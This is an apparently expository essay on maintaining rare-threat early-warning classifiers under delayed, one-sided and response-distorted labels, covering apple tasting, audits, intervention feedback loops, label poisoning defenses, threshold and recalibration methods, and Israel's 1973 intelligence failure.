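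The theory has three gaps that matter for early warning. The positive results assume that the learner already knows how likely a threat is given silence, and how to estimate this from censored data is an open question. Gaikwad showed that the upper and lower bounds match only when the two classes are about equally common. The invented system, with one threat in a thousand events, is well outside that range. No guarantee yet covers delays with a very long tail, such as those for intrusions discovered years later.

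### Learning only from alarms

Waiting longer does not help when feedback is one-sided, meaning that true labels arrive only for events that raised an alarm. This problem is usually called apple tasting, after *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). Someone sorting apples by appearance can find out whether one is bad only by tasting it, which corresponds to raising an alarm in a warning system.

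A classifier that always follows its current best estimate can keep missing a kind of attack indefinitely, because if it scores those attacks too low to raise an alarm, it never receives the labels that would correct it. To get those labels, it has to raise some alarms that the current evidence does not justify.

A short calculation shows how many. Suppose the system raises an alarm on a random share *r* of the events it would otherwise let pass. Over *T* events this produces about *rT* extra false alarms. Meanwhile a blind spot lasts until one of the attacks in it happens to draw a random alarm, which takes 1/*r* attacks on average. If the model needs *M* such corrections, the total number of mistakes is about

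*rT* + *M*/*r*.

The total is smallest when *r* = √(*M*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TM*). Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Apple Tasting* that Helmbold and colleagues proved a bound of this form, plus the false alarms the learner would have made even with full feedback. Regret therefore grows with √*T*. A hundred times as many events brings ten times as many mistakes, so the mistake rate falls, though slowly.

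For 10,000 events and one blind spot, the best *r* is 1% and the total is 200 mistakes. At that rate, it takes about 100 attacks of the kind the model misses before a random alarm catches one, or 50 years at two misses a year. The best *r* is this low because the calculation counts a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best *r* rises to 10%. The staff then have about 1,000 extra alarms a year, and the blind spot still lasts for about ten attacks.

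Raman and colleagues extended the theory to noisy labels, where even the best rule makes some mistakes, and showed that regret still grows roughly with √*T*. They also found that when labels are free of noise, the number of mistakes under full feedback is either bounded or grows in proportion to *T*. One-sided feedback adds a third possibility, growth with √*T*.

One of their examples is close to the problem of rare threats. Suppose exactly one pattern out of infinitely many is a threat. A learner with full feedback can limit itself to one mistake, because the first miss reveals the pattern. With one-sided feedback, the learner sees a label only after raising an alarm, so it doesn't find out about the miss, and mistakes grow with √*T*. If instead every pattern except one is a threat, the learner can raise an alarm on everything until its one false alarm reveals the exception, and it makes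 no more mistakes after that.

Nearly all the earlier methods relied on random alarms. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable method without randomness, and showed that in the noise-free setting this method can learn whatever a random one can. Its guarantee is weaker by a factor of about √(log *T*) for *T* events, or roughly three for 10,000 events. An organisation that must be able to reproduce every alarm might accept the weaker guarantee.

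Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, raise the extra alarms on the events whose outcomes would be most informative. Their example is card fraud, where an investigation costs money and a missed fraud costs more. They use Thompson sampling, in which the system draws one plausible set of model weights at random for each event and acts as if those weights were correct. Suppose an event's estimated probability of being a threat is below the alarm level, but 15% of the plausible weights put it above. The system then raises an alarm on about 15% of such events. Familiar harmless events almost never trigger an alarm. The regret again grows with about √*T*, and the method did better than its competitors in simulations. However, it assumes that the signs of a threat never change and that each alarm reveals the truth at once, and neither assumption holds for a warning system.

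*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, November 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order in which it examines a fixed set of cases. This applies to analysts reviewing a year of stored network logs, but not to a live warning centre. For some families of classifiers, choosing the order cuts the growth in mistakes from √*n* to log *n* or less, where *n* is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, that is about 9 mistakes instead of 100, ignoring constants. The gain disappears if the labels are noisy, or if there are arbitrarily large sets in which any single case could be the only threat, which fairly describes the search for a new kind of attack.

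### Auditing events that raised no alarm

Staff can get the same information without an alarm by auditing some of the events that the classifier let pass. In the invented system, 9,800 events pass each year, and 2 of them are real threats. A random audit of 1% means 98 checks a year and finds a missed threat about once every 50 years. Finding one a year on average would take about 4,900 checks, or half of the events that pass. By comparison, staff find one real threat for every 25 alarms they investigate.

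An audit that finds no misses is not very reassuring either. By the rule of three, 98 such checks are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3% of unflagged events, or 300 misses a year. The audit could rule out a catastrophic failure of the classifier, but it is too small to show whether the classifier misses two events a year or twenty.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that an evaluation has no confirmed cases of a rare class. If a share *p* of events belong to the class and staff check a share *b* of all events at random, the chance of having no confirmed cases among *W* events is (1 − *pb*)^*W*. For missed threats in the invented system's audit, that chance is 98% in a given year. When there are no confirmed cases, the detection rate among the audited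 events is zero divided by zero. Common software fills in 0% or 100%, but Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value. Windows without any cases are more frequent when cases cluster. In a set of 284,807 card transactions, 38% of the windows of 1,000 transactions contained no fraud, compared with the 18% expected if frauds were independent.

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on events that score just below the threshold. Suppose 400 of the 9,800 events fall in that band, including one of the two misses. The auditors check 20% of the band and 0.2% of the other 9,400 events, about 99 checks in all. They find a miss about once in five years, ten times as often with the same number of checks.

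The auditors looked where misses were common, so treating the 99 checks as a random sample would suggest about 20 misses a year, when the correct figure is 2. The correction weights each miss found by 1 divided by the probability that the auditors would check that event. A miss in the band counts as 1/0.2 = 5, and a miss elsewhere counts as 1/0.002 = 500. Averaged over many years, the weighted estimate is correct. Retraining on the audited events requires the same weights.

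In any one year, though, the estimate will usually be 0, occasionally 5 and very rarely 500. Its standard deviation is about 22 misses, compared with 14 for the purely random audit. The targeted audit is much better for finding misses but somewhat worse for counting them. Neither audit gives a useful count at this budget, so finding a few misses is probably the better aim.

A more serious weakness of targeting checks just below the threshold is that they can miss new attack methods. Events there tend to resemble attacks the model already recognises, while a new method may score near zero, where auditors hardly look. Some checks should therefore go to low-scoring events, and every event should have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for events that have no chance of being checked.

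Prati and de Faria tested this kind of weighting in simulations of the opposite problem, where labels are missing for cases the model flags. As in lending, outcomes are known for the cases the model lets through, but flagged cases are labeled only through a 10% audit. Without weighting, the labeled cases gave a detection rate 43 percentage points too low. Weighting by the true audit probability reduced the average error to 3 points, although single runs still varied by about 14 points.

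Wrong weights can bias the estimate. In one test, auditors were six times as likely to check a flagged case if it was really positive, and because the weights ignored this, the estimated detection rate came out 23 points too high. Analysts who check whatever looks odd to them create the same problem, since their hunches are partly correct in ways the score does not capture. Such checks are worth making, but the estimate should use only events drawn by a recorded random procedure, with each event's probability of being drawn written down at the time.

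Another approach fills in each missing label with the model's own estimated probability. This takes little effort and gives steadier figures, but it evaluates the model using the model's own scores. On the card data, Prati and de Faria used raw scores as stand-ins and got an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) of 0.95, when the true value was 0.01. Calibrating the scores against the labels that had arrived brought the estimate down to 0.01. On a set of network intrusions, calibrated stand-ins gave a nearly correct detection rate, but the precision estimate was 9 points too low. On the card data with simulated label delays, the estimated detection rate was 14 points too low. Calibration depends on audited cases, so without an audit nobody can check the stand-ins in the region where they matter most.

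### Misses that nobody notices

The value of an audit depends on whether misses would come to light without it. When a missile lands or a bomb goes off, the attack reveals the miss, but only after the harm is done. The invented system's threats are all of this kind, because each one precedes an attack. The maintainers will learn of both misses within the year, so a random audit adds almost nothing. If no attack follows an event within the expected period, that is good evidence that the event was harmless, unless someone prevented the attack.

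An intruder who copies files and leaves produces no such event, so six quiet months are only weak evidence that no files were copied. If no alarm went off, the label may arrive only when another organisation finds the stolen data, or never. Labels for missed intrusions of this kind come mainly from audits and independent sensors.

Combining attacks that are noticed even without an alarm with intrusions that are found only after one inflates the measured detection rate. Suppose the invented system also faced ten quiet intrusions a year and caught five. The record would show 13 threats detected (8 attacks and 5 intrusions) and 2 missed, for a detection rate of 87%. The true rate would be 13 in 20, or 65%. Retraining on that record would also favour the features of attacks that are noticed without an alarm, because the five missed intrusions would be labelled harmless.

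Even misses that are eventually discovered can inflate the measured detection rate if they take longer to discover than correct alarms take to confirm. An alarm starts an investigation immediately, whereas a miss may not be discovered until an attack months later. Early in the year, the record might show five threats detected and none missed because the missed threats have not yet led to attacks. Evaluators should therefore calculate detection rates only from events old enough for both kinds of label to have arrived, with separate rates for attacks that are obvious when they happen and intrusions that are not.

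## When the response or the adversary changes the recorded outcome

Prevented attacks and false alarms leave similar records, because in both cases the system raised an alarm and no attack followed. Staff who label events by whether an attack took place will therefore mark some correct alarms as false, and will do so more often as the response becomes more effective. An adversary can also distort the record by setting off alarms without attacking, or by getting wrongly labeled examples into the training data. Waiting longer for labels does not correct either problem.

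### How a successful response makes a correct alarm look false

Suppose 20 of the invented system's 200 yearly alarms come from one pattern, such as vehicles gathering at night near a border post. Without a response, 4 of those 20 would be followed by an attack, so the true risk is 20%. Commanders send a patrol whenever the estimated risk is at least 10%, and a patrol prevents three attacks in four. Only one attack a year then takes place, so the recorded risk is 5%.

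If the maintainers retrain the model on that record, the pattern's score drops to 5% and the patrols stop. The next year, all four attacks happen. When the maintainers retrain the model again, the score returns to 20% and the patrols resume. The cycle then repeats, so every second year three attacks happen that patrols would have prevented.

No score can be accurate under this arrangement. A score of 10% or more triggers patrols, which cut the recorded risk to 5%, while a lower score leaves the area without patrols, and the recorded risk rises to 20%. The 5% correctly forecasts the risk while patrols continue, but it is a mistake to use it to decide whether to continue them.

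Training on several years of data together only slows the cycle. If the maintainers start with one year of data from before the patrols and add each new year, the estimate falls to 12.5%, then 10%, then 8.75%, so the patrols stop after three years instead of one. In this example the attacks reveal the error, but with quiet intrusions and one-sided feedback, a score that fell below the alarm threshold might never rise above it again.

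The patrols also distort the performance figures. The record now contains seven attacks a year, of which five followed an alarm and two were missed. The measured detection rate falls from 80% to 71%, and measured precision falls from 4% to 2.5%. Someone reading those figures could easily conclude that the classifier had got worse.

Responding to alarms distorts the outcome record mostly for the useful alarms, the ones that allow someone to prevent harm. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, point out that two hospital models can have the same detection rate even if one finds patients who will respond to treatment and the other finds patients who are too ill to benefit. In a warning system, the record loses the attacks that a patrol can prevent and keeps those it can't. Naive retraining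 on that record would therefore make the model better at predicting attacks that nobody can stop.

A response can also make a false alarm look correct. If troops mobilise on a false alarm, a neighbour may mistake this for an invasion and strike first. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, uses the term "outcome feedback loop" for when a decision affects an outcome that is later used in training. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which each decision pushed the outcome 20% further in the direction of the decision. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining its error had settled at about 0.2, with predictions too high for one group and too low for the other. More data did not reduce the error because the data contained it too.

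### What repeated updating does

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out where this kind of updating leads. In their model, each round begins with a score for every case. People respond to the scores, the outcomes arrive, and analysts fit a new score that replaces the old one. Each score is then a function of the previous one:

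next score = *h*(current score).

A higher score brings a larger response and so a lower recorded risk, so *h* always slopes downward. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, a score equal to the recorded risk that results from it, and a score above that point is followed by one below it. Liley and colleagues proved that if *h* is steep at the fixed point, so that one extra point of score lowers the recorded risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at the fixed point. If small changes in the score have a small enough effect on the outcome, the scores converge, and the final score matches the risk recorded after the response to it.

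The scores converge in a gentler version of the border example. Suppose commanders scale their effort to the score and prevent a share of attacks equal to 3.75 times the score. At a score of 20% they prevent 75% of attacks, as before, and *h*(score) = 20% × (1 − 3.75 × score). The successive scores are 20%, 5%, 16%, 8% and 14%, eventually settling at 11.4%. The classifier is then calibrated, since 11.4% of these alarms end in an attack, but the response prevents only 43% of attacks. If the maintainers had kept the score at 20%, only 5% of the alarms would have ended in an attack. Liley and colleagues likewise found that the stable score is not generally the one that reduces harm most for a given budget.

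They also showed that a better method of fitting a model can produce worse measured performance, because each new model is measured against outcomes that its predecessor has already altered. An organisation might then reject a better model.

The proof assumes that each round has new cases from the same population, that the analysts use only the latest round, with features recorded before anyone responded, and that the fitted score matches the recorded risk exactly. It also assumes that the underlying risk and the way people respond to a given score never change, and that the response grows smoothly with the score. An on/off rule such as the 10% rule for patrols is not smooth, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, although the arithmetic above gives the same alternation.

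Most of this literature comes from medicine. Liley and colleagues give the example of influenza. High risk estimates lead to mass vaccination, cases fall, and a model fitted to the new figures could suggest that vaccination is unnecessary. The same mechanism applies in defence because it requires only a response that works and a record that omits the response. But the assumption that the underlying risk is constant fits defence badly, because attackers who notice a patrol may postpone the attack or move it elsewhere. Hospitals also have thousands of cases, so they can measure how well a treatment works. With only one recorded attack in 20 alarms, chance alone could move the next year's figure to zero or three.

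### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record, along with the outcome, what the defenders did, when it took effect, and whether the adversary could have noticed. Without this, maintainers can't tell a prevented attack from a change in the threat. Liley and colleagues describe naive updating as treating errors caused by the response as if they came from drift. Keeping the record mainly takes staff time, but maintainers can't tell from it alone what would have happened without the response. If every alarm of a certain kind gets a patrol, for example, they have no unpatrolled alarms of that kind for comparison.

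A second option is to estimate what the risk would have been without a response. If patrols prevent three in four attacks, a recorded risk of 5% implies an underlying risk of 5% / 0.25 = 20%. The result depends heavily on the estimated effectiveness. If patrols prevent only half of attacks, the same record implies 10%, and if they prevent nine in ten, it implies 50%. Chance adds even more uncertainty, because the 95% interval for one attack in 20 alarms is about 1% to 24%, and dividing by 0.25 widens it to roughly 4% to 94%.

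Maintainers should therefore keep data from before the response began. Schuler and colleagues note that the number of correct alarms in such data is an upper limit on the bad outcomes that responding to alarms could prevent. For the border pattern, that limit is four attacks a year.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version for medicine. One model estimates a patient's risk at the first assessment, assuming that current treatment continues, and a second handles every later change in treatment. Patients on blood-pressure drugs often have a higher risk than others, presumably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already in danger. A purely predictive model may therefore associate the drugs with higher risk, even though they lower it. Fixing the drugs' effect at its true causal value makes the predictions less accurate,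 and the two-part design is meant to limit that loss. Guards raise the same problem in a warning system, where sites with many guards may suffer more attacks because commanders post guards where they expect trouble. Clinical trials can provide the causal effect of a drug, but someone would usually have to estimate the effect of guards by judgement.

Trials would settle the question more directly. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random group of cases without a score, so that no score prompts a response, and Schuler and colleagues describe trials that suppress alarms for one group of patients. This is rarely acceptable in defence. Withholding patrols from 2 of the 20 border alarms each year would allow about one extra attack every three years. In exchange, the maintainers would observe one real threat without a patrol about every two and a half years. Almost all commanders would rightly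 refuse. Random assignment is easier to justify when both options seem adequate, such as two types of patrol, or when an intruder has reached only a decoy computer and the security team can safely watch.

Another design, which doesn't require deliberately withholding responses, compares events that score just above and just below the response threshold. These events are nearly alike, but only the higher-scoring ones get a response, so the difference in outcomes estimates the response's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that change during the study. Model updates complicate the comparison because earlier outcomes influence who gets treated later. For example, a patient with a 12% risk might get treatment while the threshold is 10%, but not after the threshold rises to 15%. The design needs many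 bad outcomes near the threshold, so it might suit common network intrusions but not a system that sees ten attacks a year.

For rare attacks, intermediate evidence is probably the most promising remedy. Captured plans, stockpiled weapons, a prisoner's account or malware already in place can show that an attack was coming even though it never arrived. If investigators found such evidence for half of the prevented border attacks, the record would contain an average of 2.5 confirmed threats in 20 alarms, or 12.5%. That is well below the true 20% but high enough to keep the patrols going.

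Investigators need time and access to gather this evidence, and a fast response may scatter the people and equipment that would have provided proof. Apparent preparations for an attack can also be an exercise or a bluff, and an adversary can plant documents. A third label, "unresolved", therefore helps with alarms that were followed by a response and no attack. Maintainers can give these cases a probability, as they can for labels that have not arrived yet, instead of counting them as harmless.

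### Alarms that an adversary provokes

An adversary can produce a run of false alarms by repeatedly doing things that look like preparations for an attack. Suppose the attackers stage 30 harmless gatherings a year near the border post, raising the number of alarms from 20 to 50. Only 4 of the 50 are real, so the estimated risk drops to 8%. This is below the response threshold, so the patrols stop.

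Every label in this example is correct, so checking labels more carefully would not reveal the problem. The 8% is also accurate. Four attacks a year are still coming, and the adversary has only raised the number of patrols needed to meet each one from 5 to 12.5. With a fixed response threshold, that increase leads to a decision not to respond. Human operators can reach the same decision without any retraining, as they get used to gatherings that aren't followed by an attack.

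### Poisoned labels

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines data poisoning as injecting crafted samples into data to degrade or manipulate a model's behaviour. The simplest form is label flipping, in which an attacker changes an example's label but not its features.

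Attackers may not need access to the training data if they can fool whatever supplies the labels. Developers of malware detectors often rely on antivirus products for labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that exploits programs on which the antivirus software and the detectors disagree. It tested the attack on eight detectors, using 30 malicious programs that the attacker wanted accepted and 30 harmless ones the attacker wanted flagged. All 60 had correct labels, and the detectors classified them correctly before the attack. The poisoning was effective when the labels came from a single antivirus product. Wrongly flagged harmless programs also matter for early warning, because they add to the false alarms that make operators stop paying attention.

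Training on disguised malware can strengthen or weaken a detector, depending on how the samples are labelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment in which disguised malware circulates publicly and a separate classifier labels it for training. If that classifier labels all of it malicious, the detector gets useful training against disguises, but if it labels all of it harmless, the poisoning is as severe as possible.

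Continual updating can prolong the effect of a wrong label. Many continually trained models keep a store of old examples and train on them again at each update, so that new data don't overwrite earlier learning. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) identifies this store as the natural target for label flipping, since a flipped example returns at every later update and the damage compounds. Each flipped label matters more when threats are rare, because if the store holds only ten real attacks, flipping one removes a tenth of them.

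An adversary who can change labels can also exploit automatic retraining. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a detector that is checked daily against events labeled by analysts. If its average accuracy across the classes falls below 90%, the system trains new models on the same events and deploys them. Suppose the invented system used this rule with two classes, and its record showed nine of ten threats detected and 98% of harmless events classified correctly. The average would be 94%. If someone relabeled two correctly dismissed harmless events as threats, the apparent detection rate would fall to 9 in 12 and the average to about 87%. The system would then replace a sound model, and the new one would score well on the daily check if it reproduced the two wrong labels. A separate set of verified cases, closed to routine editing, would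 make this much harder.

### Limiting the damage

One safeguard is to cap any single source's influence on an update. If the 30 staged gatherings all involve the same enemy unit, and the maintainers limit one unit's harmless events to a combined weight of 5, the estimate becomes 4 in 25, or 16%, and the patrols continue. The cap works only if someone recognises that the events share a source, which a capable adversary will try to hide. It also slows learning when a unit has switched to routine training. For labels, the equivalent is to require agreement between independent sources, though two antivirus products with the same weakness provide little independent confirmation.

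Maintainers can also hold new labels for a period, perhaps 90 days, before training on them. This gives contradictory evidence time to arrive and makes a sudden burst of similar events easier to spot. But it also delays any correction for a new method of attack by another three months, and a patient adversary can get around it by starting earlier.

A fixed reference model protects against slow changes. The maintainers keep an old, well-tested version, run it alongside the current one, and have a person review events that the two score very differently. Suppose a rule forbids any update that lowers a pattern's score by more than a tenth. Seven permitted updates could still take the score from 20% to 9.6%, and the maintainers would notice the drop only if they compared the current version with the original rather than with the previous one. A reference from before the patrols began also helps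 against the feedback loop caused by successful responses. The reference becomes outdated, however, and after a change of sensors many of the disagreements will be harmless.

### Israel in 1973

Israel's experience before the war of October 1973 shows how hard it can be to label even one alarm. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Its president, Anwar Sadat, had declared 1971 the "Year of Decision", but the year passed without an attack. In November 1972, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the prime minister's office received reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, rated the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal as "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." In the following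 weeks, news came that Sadat had backed away from the plan for the moment.

The next warning came on April 24, 1973, when Zeira told ministers of reports that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the released minutes. *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) reports that Zeira considered an Egyptian attack in May very unlikely because Egypt knew it was militarily inferior. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war anyway, in a redeployment known as Blue-White, but no attack came.

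Accounts differ on why, and each implies a different way of treating similar signs in October.

| Account | Was the warning right? | Implication for October |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt was not about to attack | Not for May | Give similar signs less weight |
| Israel's preparations deterred the attack | Yes | Mobilise again |
| Soviet pressure or diplomacy stopped it | Yes | Check whether the restraint still holds |
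| Sadat postponed it | Yes, but early | Expect the attack later |

The second account was widely accepted in Israel and the West. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes it, using minutes from the time and Egyptian memoirs. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. If so, there was hardly any short-term alarm to judge as right or wrong. The government did direct the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, a forecast that proved accurate.

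The Algemeiner's opinion article *Golda Meir* (2020) argues instead that Egypt and Syria had intended to attack but Soviet pressure held them back. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) says more cautiously that negotiations had "seemingly averted" an Egyptian attack in May. The Times of Israel article *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) says Sadat delayed because his Syrian ally, Hafez Assad, needed some months to absorb new Soviet weapons.

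These accounts can't all be right. Minutes taken at the time are stronger evidence than a newspaper article, but Israeli minutes are better evidence of what Israel's leaders believed than of what Sadat intended. The safest label for the spring warning is therefore "unresolved".

The uneventful May counted as a success for Zeira because his forecast had been correct, whatever the reason. The Times of Israel article reports that Dayan and Elazar did not readily challenge him afterwards. Events that spring should also have weakened the theory behind his forecasts. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* notes that Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt in April 1973, which met the first condition and so, under the theory,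 made war more likely.

Egypt then made the signs harder to read. It announced an exercise along the canal for October 1–7, and the convoys that arrived each night could pass for part of it. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* says that Egyptian media reported on October 4 that 20,000 reservists had gone home. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) adds that Syria dug in its tanks as if for defence and that a planted newspaper story described Soviet equipment at the canal as neglected. These measures were deliberate deception, but the earlier false alarms may not have been. If Sadat really meant to open fire in December 1972 and then changed his mind, his indecision misled the Israelis as much as a bluff would have.

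Israel had received 11 warnings of war from foreign sources in September. According to the Israel State Archives, the estimate jumped from "low probability" to near certainty only on October 6, after a highly placed Egyptian source reported that the attack would come that day. The army began calling up its reserves, and the attack started just before 2 p.m.

A better reading of the spring might not have changed the outcome. Mordechai Gazit, a former director-general of Meir's office, argued that Dayan and Elazar didn't mobilize the reserves because they trusted the standing army to hold, not because they shared the intelligence theory. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* quotes this view but also cites earlier false alarms as a reason for Israel's inaction. Elazar's conduct gives Gazit some support. On October 5 he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front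 even though Zeira still rated war as extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. He had allowed for the estimate being wrong, but he and Dayan overestimated how well the regular army could cope if it was.

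## Adjusting the threshold and recalibrating the scores

The smallest updates to a classifier are moving its threshold, which changes one number, and recalibrating its scores, which changes one or two. Ten attacks a year are enough to estimate two numbers roughly, but not the thousands or millions of parameters that retraining may involve. Both adjustments normally preserve the ranking of events by score, and neither can teach the classifier to recognise a new kind of attack.

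### Choosing a threshold

If the main constraint is how many alarms staff can review, the maintainers can start from a budget of false alarms. For a budget of 192, they put the threshold just below the 192nd-highest score among last year's harmless events. This takes hardly any outcome labels, because 999 events in 1,000 are harmless. If nothing else changes, next year's false alarms will usually number between about 150 and 230, since chance affects both last year's scores and next year's.

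*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) measures how well frozen thresholds kept to their false-alert budgets on new data. The models forecast when a statistical test would start flagging a stock's price as accelerating too fast for a random walk, using 350 US stocks from 2004 to 2011. Singh chose thresholds on one period for 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per stock per year, then applied them unchanged to the next period. The table gives the results for forecasts up to ten trading days ahead.

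| Budget | False alerts, model trained on a small balanced sample | Episodes it detected | False alerts, model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 1.84 |

One model stayed within about 20% of every false-alarm budget, while the other raised more than twice as many false alarms as the tightest budget allowed. With errors in the same proportions, the invented system could raise anywhere from about 157 to 445 false alarms instead of 192. A frozen threshold therefore needs checking against the number of alarms, which is easy to count.

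A budget takes no account of how bad a miss is. The alternative is to compare the cost of a review, *R*, with the extra loss from missing an attack instead of catching it, *L*. An alarm on an event with probability *p* of being a threat is worth raising when *p* × *L* is greater than *R*, so

threshold = *R* / *L*.

If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, the threshold for reviewing an event is 2%. The threshold for acting on an alarm is separate and usually much higher. Engineers sometimes try to account for how much worse a miss is by changing the ratio of threats to harmless events in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that this has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce, which is a reason to adjust the threshold instead.

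Every review budget implies a judgement about how much worse a missed threat is than a review. If the lowest-scoring event that still raises an alarm has a 1% chance of being a threat, the organisation is treating a missed threat as no worse than 100 reviews. Commanders who think missing an attack is worse than that should pay for more reviewers.

The cost rule works only if 2% of the events scored at the 2% threshold are real threats. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model can support the right decisions if it is calibrated only at the threshold. If events scored at 60% are threats only 30% of the time, the decision is the same, because both figures are far above 2%. Scarce labels are therefore most useful close to the threshold.

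### Reacting to every false alarm

The invented system raises 16 false alarms a month on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 from chance alone, so a month with 20 is unremarkable. Suppose the maintainers respond to such a month by raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms by a fifth. The expected number falls to 12.8, although nothing had been wrong. If they make a full correction like this every month, the variance of the monthly count roughly doubles, and its standard deviation rises to about 5.7. Basing each correction on the past twelve months would add very little variance but would be slower to detect a real change.

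Reacting to individual errors is worse, because false alarms far outnumber misses. If the maintainers raise the threshold by one step after each false alarm and lower it by one step after each miss, it will rise until the two are equally common. With ten attacks a year, there can be at most ten misses, and therefore at most ten false alarms. To stay at the present threshold, with 192 false alarms and 2 misses a year, the step after a miss would have to be 96 times as large as the step after a false alarm. The threshold would then drop sharply about twice a year, at times that depend mostly on luck.

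### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration usually works with odds. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the standard correction from an old score *p* to a new score *p′* is

logit(*p′*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*).

Changing *a* with *b* fixed at 1 multiplies every event's odds by *e*^*a*. Changing *b* stretches or compresses the differences between events. With *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0, odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10, and odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 100. A value of *b* below 1 corrects a model whose scores are too extreme.

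Medical researchers use the two versions for different faults. In *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, changing *a* alone corrects for the outcome becoming more or less common, while changing *b* as well corrects for possible overfitting to the original data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports that these simple changes often improve calibration a great deal, but that changing *a* alone is typically not enough for a model built on a small sample. An early-warning classifier trained on few attacks therefore probably needs both corrections, but has few attacks from which to estimate them. Singh fitted *a* and *b* only when there were at least ten positive cases, a minimum the invented system would just meet once a year.

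The maintainers can estimate *a* alone by comparing the number of threats the scores predict with the number confirmed. Suppose the scores of last year's 200 alarms add up to 16 predicted threats, but investigators confirmed 8. Halving the odds would bring the scores roughly into line with the confirmed total. However, the 95% interval around 8 in 200 runs from about 4 threats to 15, so the right factor could be anything from about a quarter to almost 1. The estimate also comes only from alarms, so applying it to events below the threshold is an extrapolation. Late or prevented attacks also count as harmless in this estimate unless the maintainers have allowed for them.

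The fitting method is also biased. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) shows that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even in samples of thousands, and gives a correction. The data it studies include 303,814 yearly records of country pairs, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Fitting *a* and *b* is a logistic regression, so the correction is worth applying when only ten of the cases are threats.

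### Correcting for a changed base rate

Sometimes the maintainers know that attacks have become more common, for example because a war has started. They can then calculate *a* directly. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a threat = (how much likelier a threat is to look like this than a harmless event is) × (base-rate odds).

If threats and harmless events each look the same as before, the first factor hasn't changed, and only the base-rate odds need replacing. Writing *π* for the old base rate and *π′* for the new one,

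new odds = old odds × [*π′*/(1 − *π′*)] / [*π*/(1 − *π*)],

which is the recalibration formula with *b* = 1 and *a* = logit(*π′*) − logit(*π*).

Suppose the base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The base-rate odds then rise from 1:999 to 1:199, a factor of 5.02. A score of 4% has odds of 1:24, and multiplying them by the same factor gives 5.02:24, or a probability of about 17%.

Attacks have become five times as common, so events that used to score 0.4% now reach the cost-based threshold of 2% and raise an alarm. A threshold set by a fixed budget would still exclude them. Because the base rate may change, Flores and colleagues recommend calibrating scores across the whole range that could end up at the threshold, here 0.4% to 2%.

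The same formula corrects for sampling. If engineers train on 10 threats and 1,000 harmless events, the base-rate odds in training are 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 999. The model might then score an event at 29% when the correct figure is 4%. *Rare Events*, a set of course notes on the work of King and Zeng, describes the correction as a change to only the intercept, *a*.

A few labels are often enough to show a large rise in the base rate. At ten attacks a year, a given month would have four or more only about 1% of the time, whereas at 50 a year, four would be about the monthly average.

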